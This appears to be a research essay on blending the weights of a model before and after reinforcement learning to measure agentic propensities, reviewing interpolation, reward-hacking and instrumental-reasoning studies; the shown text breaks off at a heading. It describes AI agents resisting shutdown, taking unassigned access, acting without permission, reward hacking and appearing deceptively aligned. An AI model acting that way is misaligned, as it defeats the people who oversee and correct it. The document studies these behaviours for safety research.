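# Measuring agentic propensities between a base model and its reinforcement-learned version: why it is rarely done and how to do it

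## What an interpolation study of agentic propensities asks

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which developers set in several stages of training. The early stages teach the model to continue ordinary text. Later stages turn it into an assistant and, increasingly, into an agent, which is a model that works through a task over many steps by running commands, reading files and calling other software. Much of this later training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic procedure scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

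An interpolation study blends the weights of two copies of a model, saved before and after a stage of training, in different proportions and tests how each blend behaves. The method bears on a question about the safety of AI agents: if reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to pursue goals on its own, does moving the weights back toward the earlier copy reduce that inclination, and does it also reduce the model's competence?

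### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, and the result is a base model, which can continue a story or a program but has had no training as an assistant. Everything after that counts as post-training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document the sequence for a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Its base models went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of pretraining and then two much shorter rounds on selected data. The reasoning variant, Olmo 3 Think, went on to three kinds of post-training:

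- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model generate its own responses and rewards those that pass an automatic check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a passed software test.

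The Olmo 3 project also applied RLVR directly to the base model, skipping SFT and DPO, and released the results as Olmo 3 RL-Zero. "Before reinforcement learning" can therefore mean either the base model or a model that has already had SFT and DPO. Comparing the base model with the finished Think model measures the combined effect of SFT, DPO and RLVR. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a researcher needs a matched pair of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), where a known stage of training turned the first into the second.

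Agentic RL extends reinforcement learning to multi-step tasks with tools. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, set out the difference formally. In the older, preference-based kind of training an episode ends after a single response a, and training maximises the expected reward r(a). In agentic RL the episode runs for T steps. At each step t the environment is in some state sₜ, which the model sees only in part, and the model takes an action aₜ, either text or a tool call. Training maximises the expected value of

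Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ), summed from t = 0 to T − 1,

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. R usually pays out when the task is complete, sometimes with smaller amounts for partial progress. Nothing in such a reward depends on permission unless the designers put it there. If the check covers only whether a job ran, an agent that borrowed someone else's credentials scores as well as one that asked first.

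That is one reason to suspect that reinforcement learning changes dispositions as well as skills. The forum essay *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* argues that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning is good at producing them, and that such reasoning tends toward self-preservation and acquiring resources whatever the final goal. A reply in the same thread objects that designers can base rewards on the means as well as the end. Older evidence comes from questionnaire results by Perez and colleagues (2023), cited in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. Questionnaire answers are weak evidence about what an agent does with a live shutdown control,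 so it is still uncertain whether reinforcement learning changes agents' dispositions.

### Mixing two sets of weights

Call the weights of the earlier checkpoint θ₀ and those of the later one θ₁. The mixture is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ₁

where λ, the mixing coefficient, is the share of the later model. At λ = 0 the formula returns the earlier model and at λ = 1 the later one. It applies to every weight separately. Take a toy model with two weights, (0.20, −1.00) before reinforcement learning and (0.60, −0.80) after it. At λ = 0.25 the first weight is 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.30, and the second is 0.75 × (−1.00) + 0.25 × (−0.80) = −0.95. Reinforcement learning moved the weights by (0.40, 0.20), and the mixture keeps a quarter of that movement.

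The weights change in a straight line as λ changes, but behaviour need not, because weights in different layers multiply one another's effects. Suppose the strength of some behaviour is the product of two weights that both rise from 0 to 1 during training. At λ = 0.5, the product is 0.25, not 0.5. If one weight instead rises from 0 to 1 while the other falls from 1 to 0, the product is zero at both ends and greatest in the middle. Real networks are far more complicated, but the example shows that behaviour at the two ends does not determine behaviour in between. The mixture at λ = 0.5 is also not the model from halfway through training, since training seldom follows a straight line.

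### Propensity and competence

Suppose an agent has to submit a job to a shared computing cluster before a deadline. Policy requires it to use its assigned account and, if necessary, request more quota or higher priority. The agent discovers that it could also submit the job under an elevated account it wasn't assigned. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built seven tasks of this type, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut. For every run, they recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took the shortcut.

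Competence is whether a model can do something when it tries, and propensity is how readily it does it when it has the opportunity and the ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes what a subject can do from what it tends to do. An agent that gets the job submitted through an official request has shown competence but, on that run, no propensity for the shortcut. An agent that cannot work the tools will also leave the elevated account alone, but this is not evidence of restraint. The distinction matters a good deal for blended models because they may simply be worse agents.

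There is some reason to think that the two can come apart. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that systems with similar capability profiles differed in propensities such as risk aversion, with predictable effects on their task performance. Risk aversion is a long way from resisting shutdown, however. The propensities at issue here are four:

- resisting shutdown, for example by tampering with the controls that are about to decommission the agent's machine;
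- acquiring unneeded access, as with the elevated account when the official route is open;
- acting without permission, for example by moving another team's cloud credits without the approval that finance rules require;
- persisting after being told to stop, which may involve no tampering at all, only carrying on with the work.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, uses the term "unsanctioned behaviour" for actions that a model takes on its own and that violate norms or human intentions. It avoids "misaligned" because that word suggests the behaviour comes from values that differ from human ones, when it may have another cause. Even an instruction to stop can be ambiguous. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recorded agent runs, gives the agent a way to verify a request's signature. Without that check, an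 agent that carries on may have taken the request for an unauthorised injection.

### Who wants the answer

Some researchers hope to keep the skills that reinforcement learning teaches while diluting the dispositions that come with them. *Selective learning* describes this goal as training models in competitive or exploitable environments "without the value drift". Blending the two models is attractive because it requires no further training. This hope assumes that a model closer to a well-behaved ancestor will behave more like it. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* similarly suggests that training methods that limit how far each update shifts the probabilities of a model's actions may make wildly unexpected solutions less likely. A commenter doubts that this restrains long-term plans, since a model can arrive at blatant cheating through natural sentences.

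Arithmetic gives this doubt some support. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unsanctioned action at each of 50 independent steps, it will take at least one in about 5% of runs. If the chance is 0.5% per step, that rises to 22%, though the difference would be hard to see in any single step. A blend that writes sentences much like its ancestor's can therefore still behave differently over a whole task.

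Other researchers want to know where the dispositions come from. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They roughly define agency as having preferences about future states, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about the preferred states. They think much of an assistant's agency could come from characters in the pretraining text, including fictional AIs, but are unsure how complete this account is. Networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so agency can also arise without such characters. In the paper's forum discussion, one reader says an especially important question is whether models stay persona-like as the amount of reinforcement learning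 grows. The essay *Foom & Doom 2* argues more firmly that pretraining is safer than reinforcement learning.

Interpolation can settle part of this dispute. If the rate of unsanctioned actions is already high at λ = 0 and hardly changes as λ increases, the reinforcement learning between the two checkpoints is not its source. If the rate rises with λ, the weight changes from that stage produce the increase. Both camps could accept this second result, because reinforcement learning may have strengthened a character that was already present or built something new. Interpolation is therefore better at identifying which training stage is responsible than at identifying the mechanism.

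### Four possible curves

The table gives invented percentages for the cluster task at five values of λ. The top row is the share of runs in which the agent completes the job. Each row below shows one way the use of the elevated account might change with λ.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence: job completed | 20 | 45 | 70 | 78 | 80 |
| Propensity falls before competence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
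| The two fall together | 2 | 6 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Sudden threshold | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 12 |
| Rise in the middle | 2 | 9 | 20 | 16 | 12 |

A researcher hoping to weaken a disposition would read the table from right to left. If propensity falls before competence, moving back to λ = 0.5 cuts use of the elevated account from 12% to 3% and lowers task completion by ten points. This welcome result would suggest that the skill and the disposition are at least partly separable along the line between the two models, but the researcher would first have to rule out that the blend had merely lost the skill of using that account.

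If skill and propensity fall together, each blend keeps about the same share of both gains, roughly 40% at λ = 0.25 and 80% at λ = 0.5. Blending then does little except weaken the agent. The propensity and the skill might be linked, for instance because both depend on persistence. Or the propensity may never have changed, and the shortcut may simply take skill to find.

Explicit reasoning has shown a sudden threshold under interpolation. In *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) blended a Qwen3 model that answers directly with a related model that reasons at length. On a mathematics test, the share of responses with explicit reasoning rose from about 1% to 100% between λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.6. If unsanctioned actions changed this abruptly, testing one blend would give little assurance about similar blends, and a developer would want to stay well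 away from the threshold.

A rise in the middle would be the worst outcome for dilution, because the blend would be more prone to unsanctioned actions than either of the two models it combines. This could happen if the later training teaches both how to find shortcuts and when not to take them, and the restraint disappears first as the blend moves back toward the base model. A damaged blend that acts erratically could produce the same rise.

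All four propensity rows start at 2% and end at 12%, while competence rises from 20% to 80%. A before-and-after comparison would therefore look the same for every row, and would suggest that a more capable agent finds more shortcuts. The intermediate blends can test that explanation. In the row where propensity falls first, use of the elevated account more than doubles between λ = 0.75 and λ = 1 while competence barely changes, so general competence is a poor explanation for the increase.

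### Why the curve does not reveal goals

Suppose a study finds that interference with shutdown drops steeply as λ falls. Järviniemi and colleagues consider a similar drop between differently trained models and suggest that the model may have less propensity for self-preservation, or less propensity to interfere with any process that humans have set up. The two would generalise differently to a threat that does not resemble a shutdown, but the shutdown test alone may not separate them. Testing more values of λ will not help, since each test measures the same ambiguous behaviour.

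Changing the environment helps more. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest comparing cases where interference would change the outcome with cases where it wouldn't. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues include a similar pair of conditions. Policy permits the shortcut in both, but the shortcut is useful for the task in only one. Running such pairs at every λ would show whether sensitivity to usefulness falls along with the raw rate. That sensitivity is closer than the raw rate to what people mean by goal-directedness.

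An interpolation study would still provide evidence only about behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues call their method behaviourist and say that it gives no direct evidence on deeper questions about how models make decisions. *Selective learning* describes the limiting case, in which a nice model and a deceptively nice one act identically throughout training and differ only in situations that training did not cover. A blend that left the elevated account alone in every run could be either nice or deceptively nice.

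## What the closest existing studies measured

A literature search found no study that mixes the weights of two related models and then measures an agentic propensity, such as resisting shutdown, in the mixtures. The search may have missed one. Several research groups have mixed weights, but they measured how the mixtures reason, how they score on toxicity tests, or how the programs they write fail. Another group has measured how readily a model reasons about evading shutdown or deceiving people, but only on checkpoints produced by training, not on mixtures.

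### Reasoning style along the path

Wu and colleagues worked mainly with two 4-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which answers directly, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, which reasons at length first. They tested mixtures of the two on AIME'25 (competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count). Each model attempted every AIME'25 problem 64 times. Mean@64 is the average percentage of correct attempts, and Pass@64 is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once.

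| λ | AIME'25 answers with explicit reasoning (%) | AIME'25 Mean@64 | AIME'25 Pass@64 | Average AIME'25 answer (tokens) | IFEval mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 46.6 | 76.7 | 15,097 | 83.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.0 | 52.2 | 86.7 | 16,794 | 79.7 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 55.8 | 90.0 | 12,448 | 70.2 |
| 0.5 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 90.0 | 11,189 | 68.8 |
| 0.6 | 100.0 | 71.0 | 90.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 |
| 0.8 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 93.3 | 17,574 | 86.9 |
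| 1 | 99.9 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 22,813 | 86.6 |

Across the threshold, from λ = 0.4 to λ = 0.6, Mean@64 rose from 55.8 to 71.0 while Pass@64 stayed at 90.0. AIME'25 has 30 problems, so each of these mixtures solved 27 of them at least once in 64 attempts, but those closer to the Thinking model solved them more often on average. A propensity study would similarly need to measure whether a mixture uses the elevated account at all in 64 runs, and in what share of them.

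The jump in explicit reasoning is probably less abrupt than it looks. Wu and colleagues counted an answer as explicit reasoning if it contained the marker that closes the model's reasoning block. At λ = 0.4 almost no answer had this marker, yet the average answer was about as long as at λ = 0.6. The mixture must therefore have been working through the problems at length without the formal block. Accuracy also climbed on both sides of the threshold. A yes-or-no label can thus show a sudden jump in a behaviour that is changing more gradually. The same could happen when measuring whether a model takes an unsanctioned action, which is also a yes-or-no label.

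On IFEval, the mixture at λ = 0.5 scored 68.8, well below both of the original models. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the mixture's long answers, which break instructions that limit length. An agent with the same weakness might violate a policy because it had lost track of it, and a study of unsanctioned actions could mistake this for a rise in propensity near λ = 0.5.

*The Thinking Spectrum* (Lan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) mixed the same two 4B models, and also a 30-billion-parameter pair from the same family. It tracked accuracy and answer length instead of the reasoning marker, and found the steepest change between λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.7. It then tested that interval in steps of 0.01, repeating each test 20 times. With the 30B pair, the threshold depended on the test. Most of the improvement came between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME24, and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the harder AIME25.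 On HMMT25, the hardest of the three, significant improvement began only around 0.69.

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, report a much larger gap between tasks. At λ = 0.5, a mixture of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used explicit reasoning in 71% of its answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but in only 13% on the harder MATH-500 and in none on AIME24 and AIME25. If an agent began to interfere with shutdown at λ = 0.7 and to use the elevated account at λ = 0.5, the difference might therefore come from how hard the two environments are rather than from the agent's dispositions.

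Yang and colleagues also tested the Qwen3 4B pair, and describe the path between the two models as smooth and monotonic. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks did change gradually, from 78.4% at λ = 0 to 81.0% at 0.3, 85.3% at 0.5 and 89.9% at 0.7, before falling slightly to 88.2% at λ = 1. But the share of answers with explicit reasoning on the same benchmarks rose from 0% at λ = 0.3 to 64% at 0.5 and about 100% at 0.7. The model's internal activity, recorded at the marker that opens the reasoning block, also changed gradually, and its main direction of variation had a correlation of 0.974 with λ. All three groups can therefore be right about the Qwen models, because internal states and average accuracy shift fairly smoothly while explicit reasoning appears over a short range of λ.

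These experiments cannot show the effect of a training stage. Wu and colleagues describe the Instruct and Thinking models as two specialists that their makers post-trained separately. Neither was trained from the other, so the model at λ = 0 is not an earlier version of the Thinking model that has yet to learn reasoning by reinforcement. Lan and colleagues hypothesise that mixing the two still approximates taking checkpoints from a training run that turns the Instruct model into the Thinking one. They base this on two similarities. Abilities on harder tasks emerge later in training and also at higher λ, and a mixture at λ = 0.8 can beat the Thinking model with fewer tokens, as if training had stopped before it went too far. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the makers used a different method, and they had no intermediate checkpoints to compare with the mixtures.

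They did show that mixtures of two such different models can work across the whole range. The 4B models' weights differ by 7.9% of the size of the Instruct model's weights, measured as the length of one long vector, and the 30B pair's differ by 3.8%. In two successful mergers from earlier work, the differences were only about 0.5% and 0.6%. Some of the mixtures scored worse on creative writing, which Lan and colleagues attributed to mixed-up formatting because human evaluation found no decline in the writing itself.

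Accuracy is a poor proxy for propensity. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes somewhat closer by measuring how a model approaches a problem. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on either multiple-choice or free-form questions. The multiple-choice models tended to write short, structured answers that considered the options side by side, while the free-form models tended to write longer ones that pursued one line of thought and checked it often. Question format affected such habits by up to 1.5 standard deviations, whereas subject matter affected them by less than 0.2. When the researchers mixed the weights of the two kinds of model, the reasoning strategy shifted smoothly from one to the other. This is decent evidence that mixing can dilute a habit as well as a skill, but the habit concerns only how to lay out an argument. None of these four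 studies tested how a mixed model responds to an instruction to stop or to an opportunity to access something without permission.

### Safety scores between base and instruct models

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) did mix real before-and-after pairs, including Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. In each pair, λ = 0 is the base model and λ = 1 is the released instruct model, which has been through all of its developer's post-training. Their main results interpolate along an arc between the two sets of weights, and straight-line mixtures gave a similar pattern.

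The study focused on calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, about 70% are right. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, post-training raised the calibration error of Gemma-3-12B (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.024 in the base model to 0.533 in the instruct model, and accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. The mixture of the two at λ = 0.4 had an accuracy of 44.3%, higher than either model, and a calibration error of 0.219.

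People who want to dilute a disposition hope for this kind of result. Post-training introduced the overconfidence, and mixing removed more than half of it without reducing accuracy on this test. But the same mixture scored only 40.7 on IFEval, against 77.1 for the instruct model, so it would be a much less useful agent.

Since the base model has had no safety training, Hu and colleagues checked whether mixing would weaken the instruct model's safeguards. They used ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark where higher scores are safer, and WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons, so lower scores are safer.

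| λ | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Gemma: IFEval | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

The last two rows matter most here. Moving Gemma a tenth of the way back toward its base model lowered its ToxiGen score by 28 points and its IFEval score by less than one. The same step lowered Qwen's ToxiGen score by about 25 points. If an agent's restraint is as fragile as this, a mixture could keep nearly all of the agent's skill and lose most of its restraint, which is the opposite of what dilution is meant to do.

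There are two reasons to be careful with that inference. First, post-training added the toxicity safeguard between the two endpoints, so moving back toward the base model was bound to weaken it eventually. A researcher who mixes a model from just before reinforcement learning with one from just after it will usually have safety training in both models. Second, the ToxiGen scores are a little suspicious. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 at λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and 43.3 at the next two values. A score this flat over half the path looks like a floor, for instance because the model gives nearly the same answer to every item. If it is a floor, the test could not have detected any further change there.

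Hu and colleagues conclude that toxicity rises toward the base model, that hazardous knowledge stays stable, and that no mixture is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures do not quite support the last claim. Every Qwen mixture scored below the Qwen base model on ToxiGen, by 1 to 2.5 points, and every Gemma mixture scored above both the base and the instruct model on WMDP. The gaps are small and reported without error ranges, so I would not rely on them much, but they go against the claim. The higher WMDP scores may only mean that the mixtures are better at answering test questions, since Gemma's accuracy on MMLU-Pro also peaked at an intermediate mixture.

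This experiment also has gaps as a study of agents. It compares models before and after all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Both safety tests measure short responses and give the model no task to pursue. A base model that scores 19.4 on following simple instructions would also fail in most agentic environments before its dispositions could matter.

### Slow programs under loose and strict rewards

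The closest anyone seems to have come to measuring agentic behaviour along a weight path is *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a programming study from Meta's FAIR laboratory. It uses programs that are correct but too slow as a controlled, harmless form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the automatic check without doing what its designers intended. For example, a program can find two numbers in a list that add up to a given total by checking every pair. This works well for 100 numbers, which make 4,950 pairs, but a million numbers make about 500 billion pairs, and the program runs out of time. If the reward depends only on small tests, the slow program gets the same reward as a fast one.

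Zheng and colleagues could therefore make the reward easier or harder to exploit by changing which tests counted. For a program y, the reward was

Rₖ(y) = 1 if y passes every test whose input is shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise.

The study ran reinforcement learning separately for k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and once more with all the tests included. Within each of three settings, every run started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems, so only the strictness of the reward differed. In pure reasoning, the model thinks and then submits a program. In tool use, it can also run Python before submitting. In agentic coding, it works in a sandboxed terminal for up to 72 turns, writing files and running shell commands. The main model had 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter model served as a check in the pure reasoning setting.

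All the trained models were then evaluated on the full set of tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On its hard problems, the models trained with loose rewards more often exceeded the time or memory limit, while those trained with strict rewards more often produced a wrong answer or crashed. The overall share of problems solved was nearly the same. The trade-off appeared only near the limit of a model's ability, which meant hard problems for the 32B model and medium ones as well for the 7B model.

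A timeout might hide a bug in a program, so Zheng and colleagues gave the timed-out programs 100 times as long to run. Between 16% and 40% of them then passed every test. The researchers had a language model judge the programs that still exceeded the limits, and manually reviewed those on which its repeated verdicts disagreed. Overall, 5% to 32% of the resource failures turned out to be wrong programs. The trade-off remained after this correction.

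Next they mixed a loose-reward model with a strict-reward model. Since neither model came from the other, λ is the share of the strict one. As λ went from 0 to 1, failures from running out of time or memory were gradually replaced by wrong answers, and the solve rate stayed almost flat. Mixing two trained models thus recovered a trade-off that had otherwise required a series of training runs. When λ was extended past the endpoints, to between −0.5 and 1.5, the type of failure kept shifting and the solve rate held up. As a result, a mixture at λ = 1.5 produced fewer slow programs than any of the trained models. Outside that range, the mixtures increasingly used up their tokens without submitting anything readable.

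Mixing is not always this stable. When Hu and colleagues raised λ above 1 in their base-to-instruct mixtures, the IFEval score fell from 75.4 at λ = 1.1 to 10.3 at λ = 2. Zheng and colleagues think a mixing direction is meaningful only when the endpoints share a starting point and differ in one controlled respect. The contrast between the two studies fits this view, but their models differ in too many other ways to prove it.

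The set of solved problems also changed a good deal while the solve rate stayed flat. Across the full range of λ, including values outside the endpoints, the mixtures solved 24.4% of the hard problems at every value, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% at only some values. Some of this variation is luck, because each mixture had only ten attempts at each problem. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success at every value of λ. If a single success counts as solving it, a mixture will solve it in ten attempts about 65% of the time, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Over several values of λ, the problem would very probably be solved at some and not at others, even with no change in ability.

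The mixtures solved different problems partly by luck, but also because they were good at different ones. Neighbouring mixtures shared more than 80% of the problems they solved, and this overlap fell steadily to about 55% for the mixtures furthest apart. If only luck were involved, the overlap would be roughly the same at any distance, provided the mixtures solved about the same number of problems.

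This finding complicates studies of propensity, because average task completion can stay level along the path even if the mixture loses the ability to do exactly those tasks that offer a shortcut and gains the ability to do others. To hold competence constant, a researcher therefore has to check that it stays level in each environment.

This is only partly a study of agentic propensities. The setting is agentic, with a terminal, files and dozens of steps, and Zheng and colleagues found that it gave the cleanest continuation of the trade-off beyond the endpoints. A flawed reward also encouraged the slow programs, which is how many people expect unsanctioned actions to arise. But the four outcome labels describe only the program the model finally submits, not what it did in the terminal along the way, and with network access blocked it had little opportunity for unsanctioned actions there.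 Nobody had told the model not to write slow programs either, so writing them broke no rule it knew of.

Both endpoints of the sweep, the loose and strict models, had also been through reinforcement learning. The sweep therefore shows the effect of making the reward stricter, but not how reinforcement learning changed the shared SFT model. Zheng and colleagues had the checkpoints to measure that change, since all the runs in a setting started from one SFT model.

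Their design suggests another way to study propensities. One could train two agents from the same checkpoint, one with a reward that ignores permission and one with a reward that is withheld when the agent acts without permission, and then mix them. Zheng and colleagues say that extending their method depends on finding rewards that reliably bring out the behaviour without changing other abilities. Their own rewards did not fully meet the second condition, since their strict models wrote faster programs and made more mistakes.

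### Instrumental reasoning at real checkpoints

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend toward self-preservation and acquiring resources. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning makes a language model more inclined to reason this way. They used saved checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think, the smaller of the two Olmo 3 reasoning models, without mixing any weights. The checkpoints were from after SFT, after DPO, 13 points during RLVR and the final release.

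Each checkpoint answered the same 76 prompts from a benchmark called InstrumentalEval, which covers evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of oneself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored every response from 0 to 1. The instrumental rate is the percentage of responses that scored at least 0.5. The table shows some of the checkpoints, along with how often a second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on whether a response scored at least 0.5.

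| Checkpoint | Instrumental rate (%) | 95% interval | Judges agree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5 |
| RLVR step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6–50.0 | 65.8 |
| RLVR step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7–44.7 | 65.8 |
| RLVR step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3 |
| RLVR step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8 |
| RLVR step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4–43.4 | 69.7 |
| RLVR step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6 |
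| RLVR final | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise in the rate of flagged responses during DPO and early RLVR, followed by a fall to below the SFT level. The evidence for the fall is stronger, because after step 275 each checkpoint had a lower rate than the one before. Most of the early rise happened during DPO, before any reinforcement learning. The count then went from 29 flagged responses after DPO to 35 at step 200, but the checkpoints on either side of step 200 had 26 and 29. One high reading among thirteen is weak evidence that early RLVR had any effect.

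The paper's main comparison, between the SFT model and the final model, covers both DPO and RLVR. Because RLVR started from the DPO model, the matched pair for reinforcement learning is the DPO model and the final model. The rate fell by 26 points between them, twice the fall that the paper emphasises.

The abstract reports p-values of 0.015 and 0.03 for the overall decline, from two statistical tests. The body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02 for what appear to be the same tests, with no explanation for the difference. All four p-values are one-sided, meaning that only a decrease counts as evidence. This makes it easier to find a significant decline, which is a generous choice when the theory being tested predicts an increase. Doubling the p-values gives their two-sided equivalents, the largest of which is 0.06.

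Between SFT and the final model, 13 prompts went from flagged to unflagged, and 3 went the other way. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, so a decline, as judged by GPT-4o, is reasonably well supported. The average score fell less sharply than the flagged rate, from 0.303 to 0.224, because many responses scored close enough to the 0.5 threshold that a modest change moved them across it.

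It is much less certain that the decline would appear with another judge. Alparslan and colleagues call the agreement between the judges moderate, and suggest that it is highest at the end because the final model's outputs are easier to classify. A simpler explanation is that Gemini flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint, in which case the share of responses GPT-4o flagged and the share on which the judges agreed would add up to about 100%. At SFT, these shares were 25.0% and 75.0%. At step 800 they were 22.4% and 77.6%, and at the end 11.8% and 88.2%. At the other checkpoints, the sum is never more than about four points from 100. The scores also fit this explanation, because at SFT and at the end the average gap between the two judges' scores equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given only zeros.

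Gemini may have applied a far stricter standard, or something may have gone wrong when it scored the responses. Either way, the two judges agreed more at the end because GPT-4o was flagging fewer responses, and only GPT-4o's scores support the rise and fall.

Alparslan and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and such reasoning can be long. The Qwen3 Thinking model in Wu and colleagues' study averaged 2,091 tokens even on IFEval. If RLVR made Olmo's reasoning longer, more responses from the late checkpoints would have been cut off before the model reached a plan, and GPT-4o would have judged only the early reasoning. That could lower the late scores even if the model's disposition hadn't changed. It could conceivably raise them too, since a model may consider a deception in its reasoning and reject it in its answer. Alparslan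 and colleagues do not report how many responses hit the limit at each checkpoint. Rerunning the first and last checkpoints with a limit of, say, 16,000 tokens would take little compute and would largely show whether the limit affected the scores.

They also used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This gives one fixed response per prompt, so a prompt that would lead the model to deceive 45% of the time can look identical to one that never would. Small changes in the weights can also produce a very different response. From SFT to DPO, 26 of the 76 labels changed, 18 upward and 8 downward. Repeated sampling would have given a rate for each prompt, and probably a smoother curve.

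The prompts don't test agentic behaviour directly. One puts the model in charge of a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend, and asks how it would handle this, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice". The model writes a single reply with no conference system to operate, and the prompt has already invited it to act covertly. Alparslan and colleagues examined whether the tone of the prompts could explain their results. Their labels for tone and framing accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores, and they found no evidence in their checks that tone explained the decline. This is useful for comparing checkpoints, but the responses only describe what a model would do. A model that has learned to write more cautiously could score lower while its behaviour with live tools stayed the same.

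At 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the final release. Between the two, 17 prompts went from flagged to unflagged and 7 went the other way. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues tested no checkpoints in between, so it is unknown whether the larger model also had an early rise. They used the same judge and benchmark as before, so this is a partial replication at best.

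If the decline is real, mixing the final model back toward its DPO ancestor should make instrumental reasoning more common, which is the opposite of what dilution is expected to do. Alparslan and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the decline, which is that rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code gives a model little incentive to gather resources or deceive anyone. Agentic RL, with long tasks and real tools, might give it much more incentive, so their result should not be generalized to agents trained that way.

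Real checkpoints also don't show what mixtures would do. Training seldom follows a straight line, so mixtures of the SFT and final models could show a steady decline with no rise. Lan and colleagues hypothesize that mixtures resemble training checkpoints. If so, mixtures of the DPO and final models should roughly retrace the sequence from 38.2% to 11.8%. The 13 saved RLVR checkpoints make it possible to test this prediction with the same 76 prompts and a longer response limit.

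## Why agentic propensities are seldom the outcome measured

Researchers can mix Olmo 3's DPO and final checkpoints and test the mixtures on the prompts that Alparslan and colleagues used, without permission or new training runs. The lack of such studies is usually explained by a shortage of matched pairs of models, the expense of agentic tests, and incentives that favour capability results. Each explanation would lead us to expect different studies to exist.

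| If the main obstacle were | one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| too few matched pairs | little interpolation research of any kind, and new studies soon after a developer releases a pair |
| the expense of agentic tests | mixtures tested on cheap written scenarios, but seldom with live tools |
| incentives | many mixtures tested for accuracy and length, and few for propensity even where the test is cheap |

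### Pairs and expense

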